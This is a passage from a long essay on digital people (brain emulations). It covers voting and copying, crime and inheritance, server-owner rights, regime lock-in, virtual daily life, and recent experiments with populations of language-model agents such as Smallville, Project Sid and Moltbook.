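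Shulman and Bostrom argue for limits on copying by imagining that humans could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely restrict the practice, since a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt any welfare system. A government might allocate permits, or require parents to post a bond that covers the child's needs. But bonds would restrain copying least in a fast-growing economy, where restraint would matter most. Suppose the bond for a copy has to pay for 100 years at $3,900 a year. Without interest, each bond is $390,000, and the bonds for an electorate created by 24 doublings total $6.5 trillion, whereas running the copies costs only $180 million a day. If investments instead return 100 per cent a year, interest on the hardware raises the running cost to about $21,600 a year per copy, but a bond of the same size pays it indefinitely. Bonds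 for the whole electorate then total about $360 billion.

Separate chambers would let humans and digital people each block laws that harmed them. The digital chamber would still need one of the other voting rules, and the difference in speed between the two groups would be a constant irritation. If the human chamber took three months over a bill, a digital citizen running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a wait of 250 years. Each chamber would probably have to govern most of its affairs alone, as in Karnofsky's example, where large groups of digital people can form virtual states and change their own regulations.

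A combination of rules would probably work better than any single one. If copies shared one vote in a digital chamber, humans had a separate chamber, and each new copy required a bond, people would lose most of what they could gain politically by copying themselves. But most digital people would still have a tiny fraction of a vote, only because employers had wanted many copies of their original.

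One proposal in *Ideas wanted* replaces votes with a composite leader to whom each citizen contributes some memories. The leader would know from experience what it is like to be poor or to lose a child. Copies share most of their memories, so people would gain little extra influence by copying themselves. But nobody knows how to combine minds like this, and Hanson assumes that ems would be too poorly understood to be reorganised in such ways.

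Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more practical among ems than among us. A ruler could run faster than her subjects and put short-lived copies of herself in posts that require trust. She could also reassure a critic without publishing state secrets. She and the critic would each send a copy into a sealed computer, where her copy would explain her reasons. The critic's copy could send out only a yes or no before both copies ended. Where clans compete for power, he expects shifting coalitions and high lobbying costs.

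### Stronger claims and safeguards for both sides

Even a fair voting system wouldn't settle how much digital minds could justly claim. Shulman and Bostrom define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human can. Robert Nozick had called such beings utility monsters and used them to object to utilitarianism, which seems to require giving them everything. A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary because it needs few resources. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it could support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. A digital mind could also feel greater pleasure. Evolution may have made our pains stronger than our pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal can add nearly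 as many. Designers could give a digital mind a better balance.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the paper conflates two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. A large population could do so collectively even if no member benefits more than a human would, or each member could benefit more. The distinction matters for digital people, whose inner lives are by definition roughly human. Their claims would be strong because they were numerous and cheap to run, whereas a designed mind might also have a much greater capacity for joy.

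Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise, such as giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian who cares only about total welfare would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

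That last step depends entirely on growth. Today, 0.01 per cent of world output is less than two dollars a year for each person. Output would have to grow 10,000-fold before that share equalled everything the world produces now, which would take about 35 years at 30 per cent a year. The compromise therefore makes sense for dividing resources in the distant future, but applying it next year would be fatal. In their later propositions, Bostrom and Shulman also see a plausible case for letting today's humanity control a much larger share, such as a tenth of all accessible resources.

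The bargain would be hard to keep. Caplan's worry that fast ems could seize human wealth applies to upheavals of every kind. If a digital society ran at 1,000 times human speed and had one revolution every 100 subjective years, it would have about 800 revolutions in an 80-year human life. Bostrom and Shulman infer that human security would require extremely stable peace and property rights. They also want several parties to share control of any automated army, and they want limits on people's exposure to highly persuasive AI.

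Digital minds would need safeguards too. Bostrom and Shulman think that two beings with the same abilities and experiences should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Nobody should create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation, and no digital mind should be made to work without informed consent. Consent isn't enough, because an unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous underclass. Equal moral status still allows some unequal treatment. For example, a state might give fewer political rights to people who were illegally copied in bulk, to remove the motive for copying them.

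One way to protect humans would be to create a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this looks like manufacturing consent, and that many people would object to engineering children the same way. They reply that a programmer has to give a new mind some set of preferences, while parents can leave a child's preferences to nature. This reply works for minds designed from scratch but not for ems, who start with the preferences of the person scanned. Changing those preferences means altering someone who already has views on the matter.

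*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes the whole list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic. It compares the list to an attempt to update the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world that no longer fits the Declaration's concepts. This criticism is stronger for minds unlike human ones than for digital people, who would be human enough to want most of what the Declaration protects.

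### Crime, punishment and inheritance

If Ada embezzles $1 million on Monday and makes 99 copies of herself on Tuesday, all 100 women remember the theft. If a court gives each of them five years in prison, one theft leads to 500 years of punishment. If it picks one by lot to serve the five years, each faces an expected sentence of about 18 days, and copying becomes an easy way to escape justice. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the law already holds a person responsible for what an earlier version of that person did. Two fresh copies may be more alike than a woman of 60 and the same woman at 20, so related copies might share responsibility. All 100 can repay the $1 million together, but sharing works badly for prison sentences. A law might treat copying oneself after a crime as a further offence.

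If Ada splits into copies and one of them then steals, only that copy seems guilty, unless Ada planned the theft before splitting. Hanson notes that archived copies could clarify what someone knew and intended. A court could run a copy of Ada archived the evening before the theft and question her. But that copy would be a person giving evidence against herself about a crime she had not yet committed, and the court would have to decide whether to keep running her afterwards.

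If a convicted murderer's clan had a recent archive of him, executing him would erase only a few minutes of his memory. A court could order the archives destroyed as well, including those from before he had thought of killing anyone. A prison sentence would have to specify how fast the prisoner runs. At 1,000 times human speed, he would experience ten years in under four calendar days, too short a time to protect the public. If he were instead held for ten calendar years at a thousandth of human speed, the sentence would feel like less than four days to him. Threats of punishment would hardly deter a copy who expected to end within the hour. For groups whose members willingly sacrifice themselves, Bostrom and Shulman suggest punishing the group by obstructing its goals, or punishing whoever created it.

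Property is easier to settle if people agree on terms before they split. In Karnofsky's example, each copy has its own rights and no debts to its creator, but doesn't get the creator's house. Ada could decide beforehand that whoever wakes in the new computer gets a tenth of her savings, and both women would remember agreeing. Inheritance after an accident is harder. If Ada's hardware is destroyed and her family restarts her from last week's archive, it's unclear whether her daughter inherits. Treating the accident as a legal death would leave the restored Ada with nothing, but otherwise large fortunes might never pass to anyone else.

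A copy's most valuable possession may be her trained mind, which the other copies also have. If one of them sells it to a rival firm, they all lose their livelihood. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think the law might have to restrict such sales, even though this limits what a person may do with herself.

Stealing such a mind would be a form of kidnapping. The thief could copy the file and leave the original running, so the original might never learn that a copy of her was working for a criminal. Hanson expects most ems to fear torture, slavery and exposure of their secrets, though a few might let anyone copy and run them. States would have similar worries about invasion. Killing a human population ends its production, but an invader could replace a digital population, leave its computers intact and keep the output, which would make conquest more profitable than it is now.

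### Whoever owns the server

Whoever owns the server a digital person runs on controls what she senses, how fast she runs and whether she runs at all. Cold Takes describes what could happen if the law let server owners run whatever they wanted, including digital copies of anyone. They could force copies to work, experiment on them, or publish them so that anyone with a server could abuse them.

Karnofsky suggests that a government enforce a set of basic rights from the beginning. Besides the long server contract described earlier, the Cold Takes FAQ suggests that new digital people should know that they are digital and how to reach people who can help. They would start with money in a bank account and surroundings free of violence. Server owners would need consent to make significant changes to those surroundings, and would have to stop running anyone who asked to stop existing. Only adults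 could be copied at first.

These rules are a good minimum, but they let the owner stop running a person who can't pay once her contract expires, and that eviction could last forever. Requiring the owner to store her file and release it to another server would cost little by comparison. The tenant's right to stop also needs some protection against an owner who makes her life unpleasant until she asks to end it.

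Legal rights would do little to protect digital people unless someone could inspect the computers they run on. Bostrom and Shulman compare the abuse of digital minds on a private computer to child abuse in a private home, and think some equivalent of child protection would be necessary. A digital inspector could search the whole machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then erase her memory of everything else. Both sides could check her source code beforehand. Hanson imagines copies of police officers doing much the same. Encryption might still hide a great deal from such inspectors.

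Whether all this is feasible depends on how much hardware it takes to run a person. If one mind fills the memory of 1,250 advanced chips, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres, which are hard to hide. If one chip is enough, a large digital population would be possible but hard to protect, because inspectors may have to look in every office and basement.

### How a regime could become permanent

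Dictatorships can change when the dictator dies, his heirs quarrel, or his subjects' children grow up with other ideas. Cold Takes explains how digital people might remove these sources of change. Digital people need not age, so a ruler and his supporters can stay as they are for as long as their servers run. Their surroundings need not wear out either.

A government could also take control of the virtual environment. For example, a community of digital people might set up its own state, which then turns authoritarian and whose leader repeals the laws that protect basic rights. He then rewrites the software, or sends robots to alter the servers, so that nobody inside can change who rules. If a plot begins to succeed, the environment blocks the decisive act or returns everything to an earlier saved state. After such a reset, the plotters would not remember rebelling, but the leader could still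 have a list of their names.

Outsiders could still hack or destroy the servers. As a last step, the community could make this harder by settling around another star. Even the nearest is more than four light years away, so a rescue mission would take at least four years. Inhabitants running 1,000 times faster than humans would experience at least 4,000 years in that time. Perhaps few outsiders would care enough to try.

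Karnofsky observes that the same methods could prevent tyranny. The environment could make it impossible to repeal basic rights or to hold office beyond a fixed term. Bostrom and Shulman likewise imagine AI systems that enforce constitutions and treaties, including exact copies of minds committed to the task. They note that such systems could protect a minority or a tyrant equally well. They advise against making many permanent choices early, especially any that remove the wish to reverse them. A permanent ban on slavery is attractive, but most past societies would have used the same power to make worse rules permanent.

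Hackers could undo either kind of lock-in, especially if the guards are all copies of one mind and share its weaknesses. If two rival states wanted a shared enforcer, the side better at programming could also plant hidden flaws in it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting the less skilled side design the enforcer and the more skilled side inspect it, which works only if the less skilled side can design one.

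Rival states threaten a regime that has frozen itself. If its neighbours' economies double every year while its own stays the same size, they will grow about a thousandfold relative to it in a decade. The regime also depends on hardware. Chips wear out, so even a society whose people never age needs factories, or suppliers who could refuse to deliver.

A regime could also change from within. If minds grow inflexible with experience, as Hanson expects, a ruler running at 1,000 times human speed would become inflexible within months. He could replace himself with an archived copy, but the copy would know nothing that had happened since it was made and might make different decisions. He could run more slowly to delay the problem, but ministers running faster would then experience centuries between his meetings, which they could use to plot against him.

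These weaknesses make permanent tyranny much less certain than the three steps suggest. They matter most in a world of competing states, and would offer little protection against a single world government that controlled its own chip factories. Digital lock-in is therefore most dangerous if one group first gains power in some other way, because ageing and the need for loyal human soldiers would no longer limit how long it kept that power.

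### Law and opinion today

Current law mostly disfavors rights for digital people. Idaho enacted a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and objects, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies. Legislators wrote these measures with chatbots and rivers in mind, not ems, so a court might one day have to decide whether a scanned person counts as an artificial intelligence.

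Public opinion is less settled. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, 38 per cent of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it. These views are compatible, since someone may want to prevent the creation of such minds but protect any that exist. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* doubts that any government would grant substantial protections at present, but warns that a dramatic incident, persuasive AI or campaigning by AI companies could change that quickly.

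Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose a partial status for AIs in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI could face penalties without having a vote. Their example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and causes harm years after its owner has died. The law already gives legal status to some things without requiring anyone to believe they are conscious. Maritime law has long dealt with absent owners by letting claimants sue the ship itself and have it seized. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017 to recognise the local Māori people's relationship with it as an ancestor.

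In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue when they are harmed. They argue that these rights would make humans safer, because an AI that can gain from trade and has property to lose has less reason to attack people.

Partial status suits digital minds whose consciousness is in doubt, but an em who remembers voting last year would lose out under it. Copying also weakens the comparison with ships. A ship has only one hull for a court to seize, while an agent with copies in ten countries loses little when officials seize one of them. Leibo and colleagues stress that anything with legal duties needs a stable address, perhaps a cryptographic one. For digital people, somebody would have to keep a register of every copy, which again requires close monitoring of computers.

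### Copying and the case for a break

The strongest argument that digital people would be a discontinuous change seems to be that institutions that assume nobody can copy a person would fail. This argument assumes only that copying is possible and that the law regards the copies as persons. It doesn't depend on an economy that doubles in months, or even on cheap hardware, since a population too small to affect wages would already raise these questions of governance.

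The law already deals with one kind of person that can multiply, the company. A company can set up a hundred subsidiaries in a week, and governments treat them as one group for some taxes and give none of them a vote. Existing law might therefore need only modest changes to handle digital people's contracts and debts. Company law doesn't help with votes, prison or the right to stay alive, because a company can't suffer and loses nothing of its own when a court winds it up. A state could keep its old institutions, including its elections, by refusing to recognise digital people as persons, but most of the people living under its laws might then be someone else's property.

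## What would everyday life in a virtual world be like?

Even if the law protected digital people from the owners of their servers, their daily lives would depend on how much they had to work, how fast they ran, and how much anyone could alter their minds as well as their surroundings. Hanson, Karnofsky and Bostrom have each described such lives, but at different stages of history, so they disagree less than they first seem to.

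### Three accounts

In Hanson's *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, most ems live in a few tall, hot cities, where computers take up about half the space and cooling and transport pipes the rest. Iced water flows in, and waste heat drives hot winds up into the clouds. The ems themselves see a virtual city of sunlit spires above green boulevards. They never feel intense hunger, cold or pain, and they eat only if they want to. But they work for at least half of their waking hours, because their wages barely cover the cost of running them. Hanson expects intelligent background characters to be too expensive for them, since a virtual waiter who could hold a real conversation would need about as much computing power as a customer.

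Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* starts closer to the present. Your friend Alice video-calls to tell you she has gone digital. A clinic anaesthetised her, sliced up her brain and scanned it, and she woke on a mountainside without her chronic back pain. She can now change her body whenever she likes. She can't hug her old friends, but she compares this to moving to another country. Others follow because they are dying, want to meet someone, or have a job offer that requires them to run at their colleagues' speed. Families with young children hesitate longest, because they all have to go together.

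Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that superintelligent AI has turned out well, nobody's effort is needed for any practical purpose, and people can reshape human nature. His subject is broader than digital people, but they would be well placed to live like this. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes one version as a virtual universe where people can change their material conditions as easily as their desktop wallpaper.

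| | Hanson | Karnofsky | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Mostly work, at about 1,000 times human speed | Ordinary working days, later at colleagues' speed | All leisure |
| Home | Beautiful virtual city inside a hot, crowded real one | Mountainside, town and bedroom | Anything the resident wants |
| Health | No illness, but minds slowly grow inflexible | No back pain, and a choice of bodies | Perfect, with minds open to editing |
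| Relationships | Mostly within teams that firms copy together | Friends and relatives who go digital one after another | Companions who may still need each other |
| Death | A copy's end counts as forgetting | A copy may object and bargain | Optional, perhaps with zones of real danger |
| Purpose | Work that each em agreed to before copying | Job, family and friends, as now | Art, games, ritual and invented challenges |

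Money explains most of these differences. Hanson's ems have to pay rent on their hardware in a competitive market, while Bostrom's people have no bills. Karnofsky describes only the first years of the change and expects life to become much less familiar soon afterwards.

### Living a thousand times faster

Hanson's typical em runs at speed 1,000, so everything outside the computer seems to take a thousand times as long.

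| Event | Calendar time | How long it feels |
|---|---|---|
| A signal travels 100 km through optical fibre and back | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| A slow network delays a reply | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |
| A radio signal reaches the Moon and returns | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes |
| A human talks on the phone | 10 minutes | 1 week |
| The Earth turns once | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| A month passes | 1 month | 83 years |

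Two fast people 100 kilometres apart could talk, but with awkward pauses. Between London and New York, a reply would seem to take nearly a minute even over a perfect cable, so they would send messages instead. People who wanted easy conversation would run on computers in the same city. They could move there quickly, since a digital person can travel as data, but physical goods would seem slow. A van that crosses the city in 18 minutes would seem to take 12 days.

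Differences in speed would separate people more than distance does. If two friends talk every Sunday and one of them starts running 1,000 times as fast as the other, she would wait 19 years between calls. She could slow down to talk to him for an hour, but her colleagues, still at the faster speed, would go six weeks without her.

Hanson expects people to settle into a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the next, so that everyone has company. He expects faster groups to have higher status and each speed to develop its own culture. He suggests that some couples might live at different speeds, with the slower partner speeding up for their time together. For example, if a woman ran at 1,000 times human speed and her husband at 125 times, and he matched her speed for three hours of each of her days, he would experience a little over two and a half hours during her other 21.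 Their time together would take up an eighth of her life but more than half of his, and she would age more than four years for each of his.

### Small bodies and virtual offices

A digital person who wanted to handle physical things at high speed would need a small body. A hand that moves at one metre a second takes a second to cross a metre but only a thousandth of a second to cross a millimetre. The body therefore has to shrink in proportion as the mind speeds up, and a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's would need a body about two millimetres tall.

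In his 1994 paper, Hanson considered someone with a body seven millimetres tall who thinks and moves about 260 times as fast as a human. This person might live among tiny trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day. Gravity would seem 260 times weaker, so a cup knocked off a table would appear to take about six seconds to reach the floor.

Heat would be the main discomfort. Hanson estimated that such a body would use 16 watts, less than a human brain, but it would have only about 27 square millimetres of skin. If it lost heat only by radiation, its surface would reach roughly 1,500°C, close to the melting point of iron. Hanson therefore wrote that these people would glow like Tinkerbell in air, or might live underwater. He thought billions could live in one high-rise building with enough power and cooling, but a billion of them would give off 16 gigawatts, about the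 output of 16 large power stations. Larger, slower bodies could run much cooler.

Most ems would avoid these problems by working in virtual offices, though the office would still have to represent accurately the facts their work depended on. A digital crane operator could make the harbour look like a toy set, but each toy container would need the weight and position of a real one. If the real crane took two minutes to move a container, an operator running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a wait of about 33 hours. She would have to supervise many cranes, slow down, or pause between moves. Physical work would therefore keep some digital people near human speed even if their friends in finance or software ran much faster.

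### Copies, backups and survival

Alice tells her friend that going digital was like waking from any other operation. Whether she is right depends on what survival requires. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that survival may not require identity. Suppose surgeons move each half of a man's brain into a new body, and both patients wake with his memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, most people would say that he had survived. The success of the other transplant can hardly make the outcome as bad for him as death. But he can't be identical to both patients, since they are two people. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, even when it branches. This continuity consists of the links of memory, intention and character between earlier and later selves.

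Parfit also imagined a machine that creates a replica of him on Mars but leaves the original on Earth with a few days to live. He thought that dying while the replica lived on would be about as good as ordinary survival. The rival view is that even an exact copy is a different person from the start. On that view, a backup would give a family someone just like the person they lost, but would do nothing for the person who died.

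In Karnofsky's second sketch, a copy has to face this question. You copy yourself for a day to meet a deadline, and you wake as the copy in a hotel room, to a video call from the original, who asks you to write half of a report, have a good dinner and go to sleep. Tomorrow the original will carry on with your life, lacking only your memories of today. You object that you had pictured yourself as the permanent one. The original eventually offers you three choices. You can finish the work and "wake up as the original", finish it and retire to a slower community, or stay at full speed as a kind of identical twin who may never make a temporary copy again.

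On Parfit's view, the copy loses only a day of memories under the first choice, which is a small loss. The loss grows with time, so a copy who had lived for ten years and fallen in love would lose much more. On the rival view, the copy dies after a single day of life, and the original's agreement doesn't settle the matter because the original is a different person. Karnofsky's company is wise to offer alternatives, but the copy hears about them only after refusing the first request. Before that, the original says that refusing will just mean a missed deadline and the same ending.

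Hanson expects ems to ask "Do I want to remember this?" instead of "Should I die?" In 1994 he compared a copy's end to forgetting a party because you were too drunk. A reader on Overcoming Bias objected that the drinker's brain carries on from the party to the next morning, while nothing carries on from the copy. The reader added that competition might favour copies who knowingly accept death, as honeybees do for the hive. In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson predicts that copies will see themselves as part of a larger creature that won't remember this part, because that attitude helps them get along. He may be right about what they will believe, but that belief could spread because it is convenient, even if it is false.

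Retirement could become expensive, though it looks like a safe choice for anyone unsure which view is correct. Suppose a worker at speed 1,000 makes one short-lived copy in each day she experiences, or 365,000 copies in a calendar year. At the lowest running costs given earlier, running her costs about $3.9 million a year. If all her copies retired at a thousandth of human speed, each year's retirees would add $1.4 million to the annual bill, and after three years they would cost more than she did. At a millionth of human speed, a year's retirees would cost only about $1,400, but a calendar year would feel like half a minute to them. Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two before something stranger replaces it, so retirement at that speed could feel about a minute long.

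### Would a virtual life be worse for being virtual?

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known reason for thinking so. He imagined an "experience machine" that could give you any experience you liked. New England Skeptical Society's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment* (2024) describes the offer as an irreversible move into a fake life of perfect health, wealth and adventure. Nozick expected most people to refuse. According to the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, he thought we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them, and that the machine would confine us to a world people had made. The philosopher Roger Crisp, quoted in the New Statesman (2025), takes Nozick to mean that a good life needs contact with reality. For instance, we want to be kind, not just to have the experience of kindness.

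Chalmers argues in his 2022 book *Reality+* that virtual worlds are real. A virtual table is a real object made of data, and people who sit at it knowing what it is are not deceived. He also points out that Nozick's experience machine runs a programme fixed in advance, while people in a shared virtual world make their own choices and deal with each other. He therefore thinks a virtual life can be as good as a physical one. He discusses free will inside the experience machine separately, in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*.

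Nozick's first two concerns are weak objections to a shared world. A digital novelist really writes her novel, and if she sits up all night with a grieving friend, she is being kind to a real person. His concern about a world made by people is harder to answer. A virtual forest contains only what somebody put there or what the software generates, so nobody walking in it could discover an unknown species of beetle. Digital people could still study the physical world through instruments, though, and most humans now spend their days among things that other people made.

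The objection would fully apply to someone whose husband, without her knowledge, was an unfeeling puppet. Hanson's world contains a milder form of this deception. His ems sometimes agree to enter simulations they can't tell from reality at the time, for example to test their loyalty, and they grow suspicious whenever something unusual happens. An em in that position might comfort a friend without knowing whether the friend was really there.

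Our reluctance to enter the machine may also come partly from attachment to our current lives. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and many chose to stay. An em whose friends, work and memories were all in a virtual city might also want to stay there.

In *The Experience Machine*, Gualeni values virtual worlds as tools for exploring who we are, and doesn't expect them to satisfy us completely. Copying people would make such exploration far more powerful. In Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes, people find out whether meditation suits them by having a copy practise it for years. New Yorkers send copies to live in Chicago, and a copy who regrets the move can choose to let another copy of the New Yorker take her place. A copy running at 1,000 times normal speed could try a new career for five years in less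 than two days. But a copy who tried the wrong career would still live through all five years of it, and if she is a different person from the original, she would have done so for someone else's benefit.

### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Hanson's ems have to work to pay their rent, so they have little need to look for a purpose. Bostrom's question about purpose applies to people who have retired, or whose society has become so rich that work is pointless. In *Deep Utopia*, a review of Bostrom's book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy means that machines do all the jobs, and Bostrom thinks a culture of hobbies, art, sport and conversation could deal with that. Deep redundancy means that even efforts to improve yourself are pointless, because tiny robots can exercise your body while you sleep and AI can edit new skills into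 your brain.

Bostrom first answers that such a life could be so full of pleasure and beauty that it would make up for any lack of meaning. For people who think bliss alone is cheating, Astral Codex Ten goes through his other suggestions in order of strictness. They could study great art with a better critic's mind, or enjoy small pleasures that never wear out, such as tea. They could play games and climb mountains, since climbers value reaching the top of Everest on foot even though helicopters exist. If they need their efforts to matter to someone else, one person could vow to be sad unless another reaches the summit, which the reviewer finds gimmicky. For the strictest readers, Bostrom suggests religious ritual and duties to ancestors, which no robot can perform for you. The reviewer doubts that worship would mean much once vastly cleverer people had worked out which religion, if any,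 was true. He likes only one idea without reservation, Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones with no rescue, where a climber who falls really dies.

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), an upload named Peer has a more drastic remedy for boredom, which is software that gives him a new passion at random intervals. At one point it is carpentry. He has made 162,329 table legs and sincerely can't imagine anything better than reaching 200,000. Bostrom's example of a lasting pleasure, a 162,330th cup of tea, appears to be a reference to Peer. Many readers will find Peer's contentment disturbing, because it would be just as great if he were making doorknobs. But he chose to have software set his passions, while most people now get theirs from upbringing and chance.

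The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value, which deep redundancy would prevent. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton finds this theory plausible but objects that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* mentions another source of purpose from the book, a friend who needs you personally. This is probably the best answer for humans, because no machine can be you. It is weaker for digital people, because if your friend needs company while you are busy, a copy of you can go and would at first be just as good. You would become irreplaceable again only as you and your friend built up memories that your copies didn't share. Hanson expects people to protect their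 relationships by inviting only one member of each clan of copies to any social occasion.

He also doubts the premise, and in his Overcoming Bias post on the book he calls it "quite unlikely" that people like us will long stay rich, at peace and in control of far more capable beings. He adds that Bostrom's ideals are those of academics in rich Western countries, and that people from other times might care more about honour or having many descendants. This is a fair criticism of *Deep Utopia* as a forecast, but Bostrom also uses the extreme case to find out what we value, which doesn't require it to be likely.

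### What would stay familiar?

Hanson expects much of ordinary life to survive because engineers will have copied the brain without understanding it. They will be able to make small adjustments to a mind but not redesign it, so ems will still fall in love, get bored, seek status and tell stories about conflict. He thinks the most deeply rooted traits will last longest, especially those that support social life or that we share with most mammals. Work teams under pressure will swear and tease each other. Religions will continue, but their leaders will have to decide who is responsible for a copy's sins.

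Family life would change more. Sex would be only for recreation, children would be rare, and a heartbroken digital person might go back to a version saved before the affair began. Doing so would end the version who remembers the affair, which raises the same question as ending a short-lived copy.

Hanson calls many of his conclusions weak guesses, and Caplan's complaint on Econlib that the book's reasoning "isn't very rigorous" applies most to details like swearing and song. The general argument for continuity is stronger, but it holds only while brains are too complicated to redesign. Karnofsky similarly says that digital people could change their bodies easily, but their personalities much less easily. If researchers learned to edit minds as freely as scenery, people could choose whether to feel grief or boredom, and life would start to resemble Bostrom's world or Peer's workshop. A million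 ems working on the problem at 1,000 times human speed might solve it within a few calendar years, which they would still experience as thousands of years of recognisably human life.

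## What have populations of software agents shown so far?

Nobody can compare these pictures of daily life with a real society of digital people, but since 2023 researchers have filled simulated towns and social networks with AI agents and watched what they did. In most of these experiments, an agent is a language model combined with a written character description and a file of memories. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of human writing.

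### A party, a tax vote and a religion

The best-known early example is Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent had its own personality and a record of everything it had experienced. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how agents spread invitations to a Valentine's Day party and turned up on time, apart from a few latecomers. But a human user had typed in the plan for the party, so the agents did only the organising themselves. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Smallville simulations ran for one to seven simulated days, which is too short to tell whether a custom would last.

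A company called Altera then moved larger groups of agents into the video game Minecraft. In one experiment from its report, *Project Sid* (2024), villages of 30 agents started with identical personalities and the shared goal of building an efficient village. Within 20 minutes they had divided into farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths. When Altera removed the software that let agents infer each other's goals, they no longer settled into different roles. The division of labour therefore came from agents observing each other, though Altera used another language model to judge each agent's role.

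Altera also gave 25 agents a constitution that taxed a fifth of their goods, and three more agents campaigned for or against the tax. The taxpayers obeyed the law, and halfway through each 20-minute run they voted on changes to it. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, they cut the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and payments fell to 9 per cent. The agents could change a rule and follow the new one, but Altera had designed the tax, the voting system and the campaigners.

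In the largest experiment, 20 of 500 agents were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, and were told to convert the others. Altera counted any agent that used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and the number was still rising after two hours. This measure would also count an agent that only asked what a Pastafarian is, and the result comes from a single run. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (2025) introduced the project as a simulation of 1,000 agents, but runs of that size overloaded the game server. Altera says its agents lack strong drives such as survival and curiosity, and that models trained on human writing can't show how democracy or money would arise from nothing.

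### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Owners run the agents on their own computers and describe each agent's character in a text file. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. Some discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

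Much of this activity turned out to involve people. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers found only about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found a flaw that let anyone post as any agent. Li tried to separate the agents' own behaviour from their owners'. An agent left alone checks the forum on a schedule, so it should post at regular intervals, while a person telling it to post will make those intervals less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggested an autonomous agent, and one above 1 suggested human influence. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 per cent looked autonomous and 55 per cent looked human-influenced. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

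The percentages are less reliable than the evidence about fake accounts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that 99 of the 100 busiest long-lasting accounts also had irregular rhythms. One produced 58,995 posts and comments, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which is too fast for a person to have prompted each one. Li counted only posts, so the two measurements differ, but some of the "human-influenced" accounts may have been running badly timed scripts.

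The agents that did act alone formed few lasting relationships. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. In 91 per cent of the threads with comments, the original poster never replied. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. By the end, 93 per cent of the agents that had acted at least five times had stopped. The agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until the platform made voting an explicit step in the checklist they download and carry out.

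Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook developed its own norms. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to feedback, and that no lasting leaders appeared. But Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that the agents responded strongly to rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. These findings could both be true if agents imitate the posts in front of them but remember little afterwards, which would make it hard for them to maintain institutions that depend on past agreements. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that the agents' memory files are optional and usually omit most of what they have read.

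The site outlasted most of its early users. Meta bought it on 10 March 2026, and *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, shows no break in activity around that date. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open that agents may be social in some way that doesn't resemble human conversation, but nobody has yet shown what that would be.

### Five towns with the same constitution

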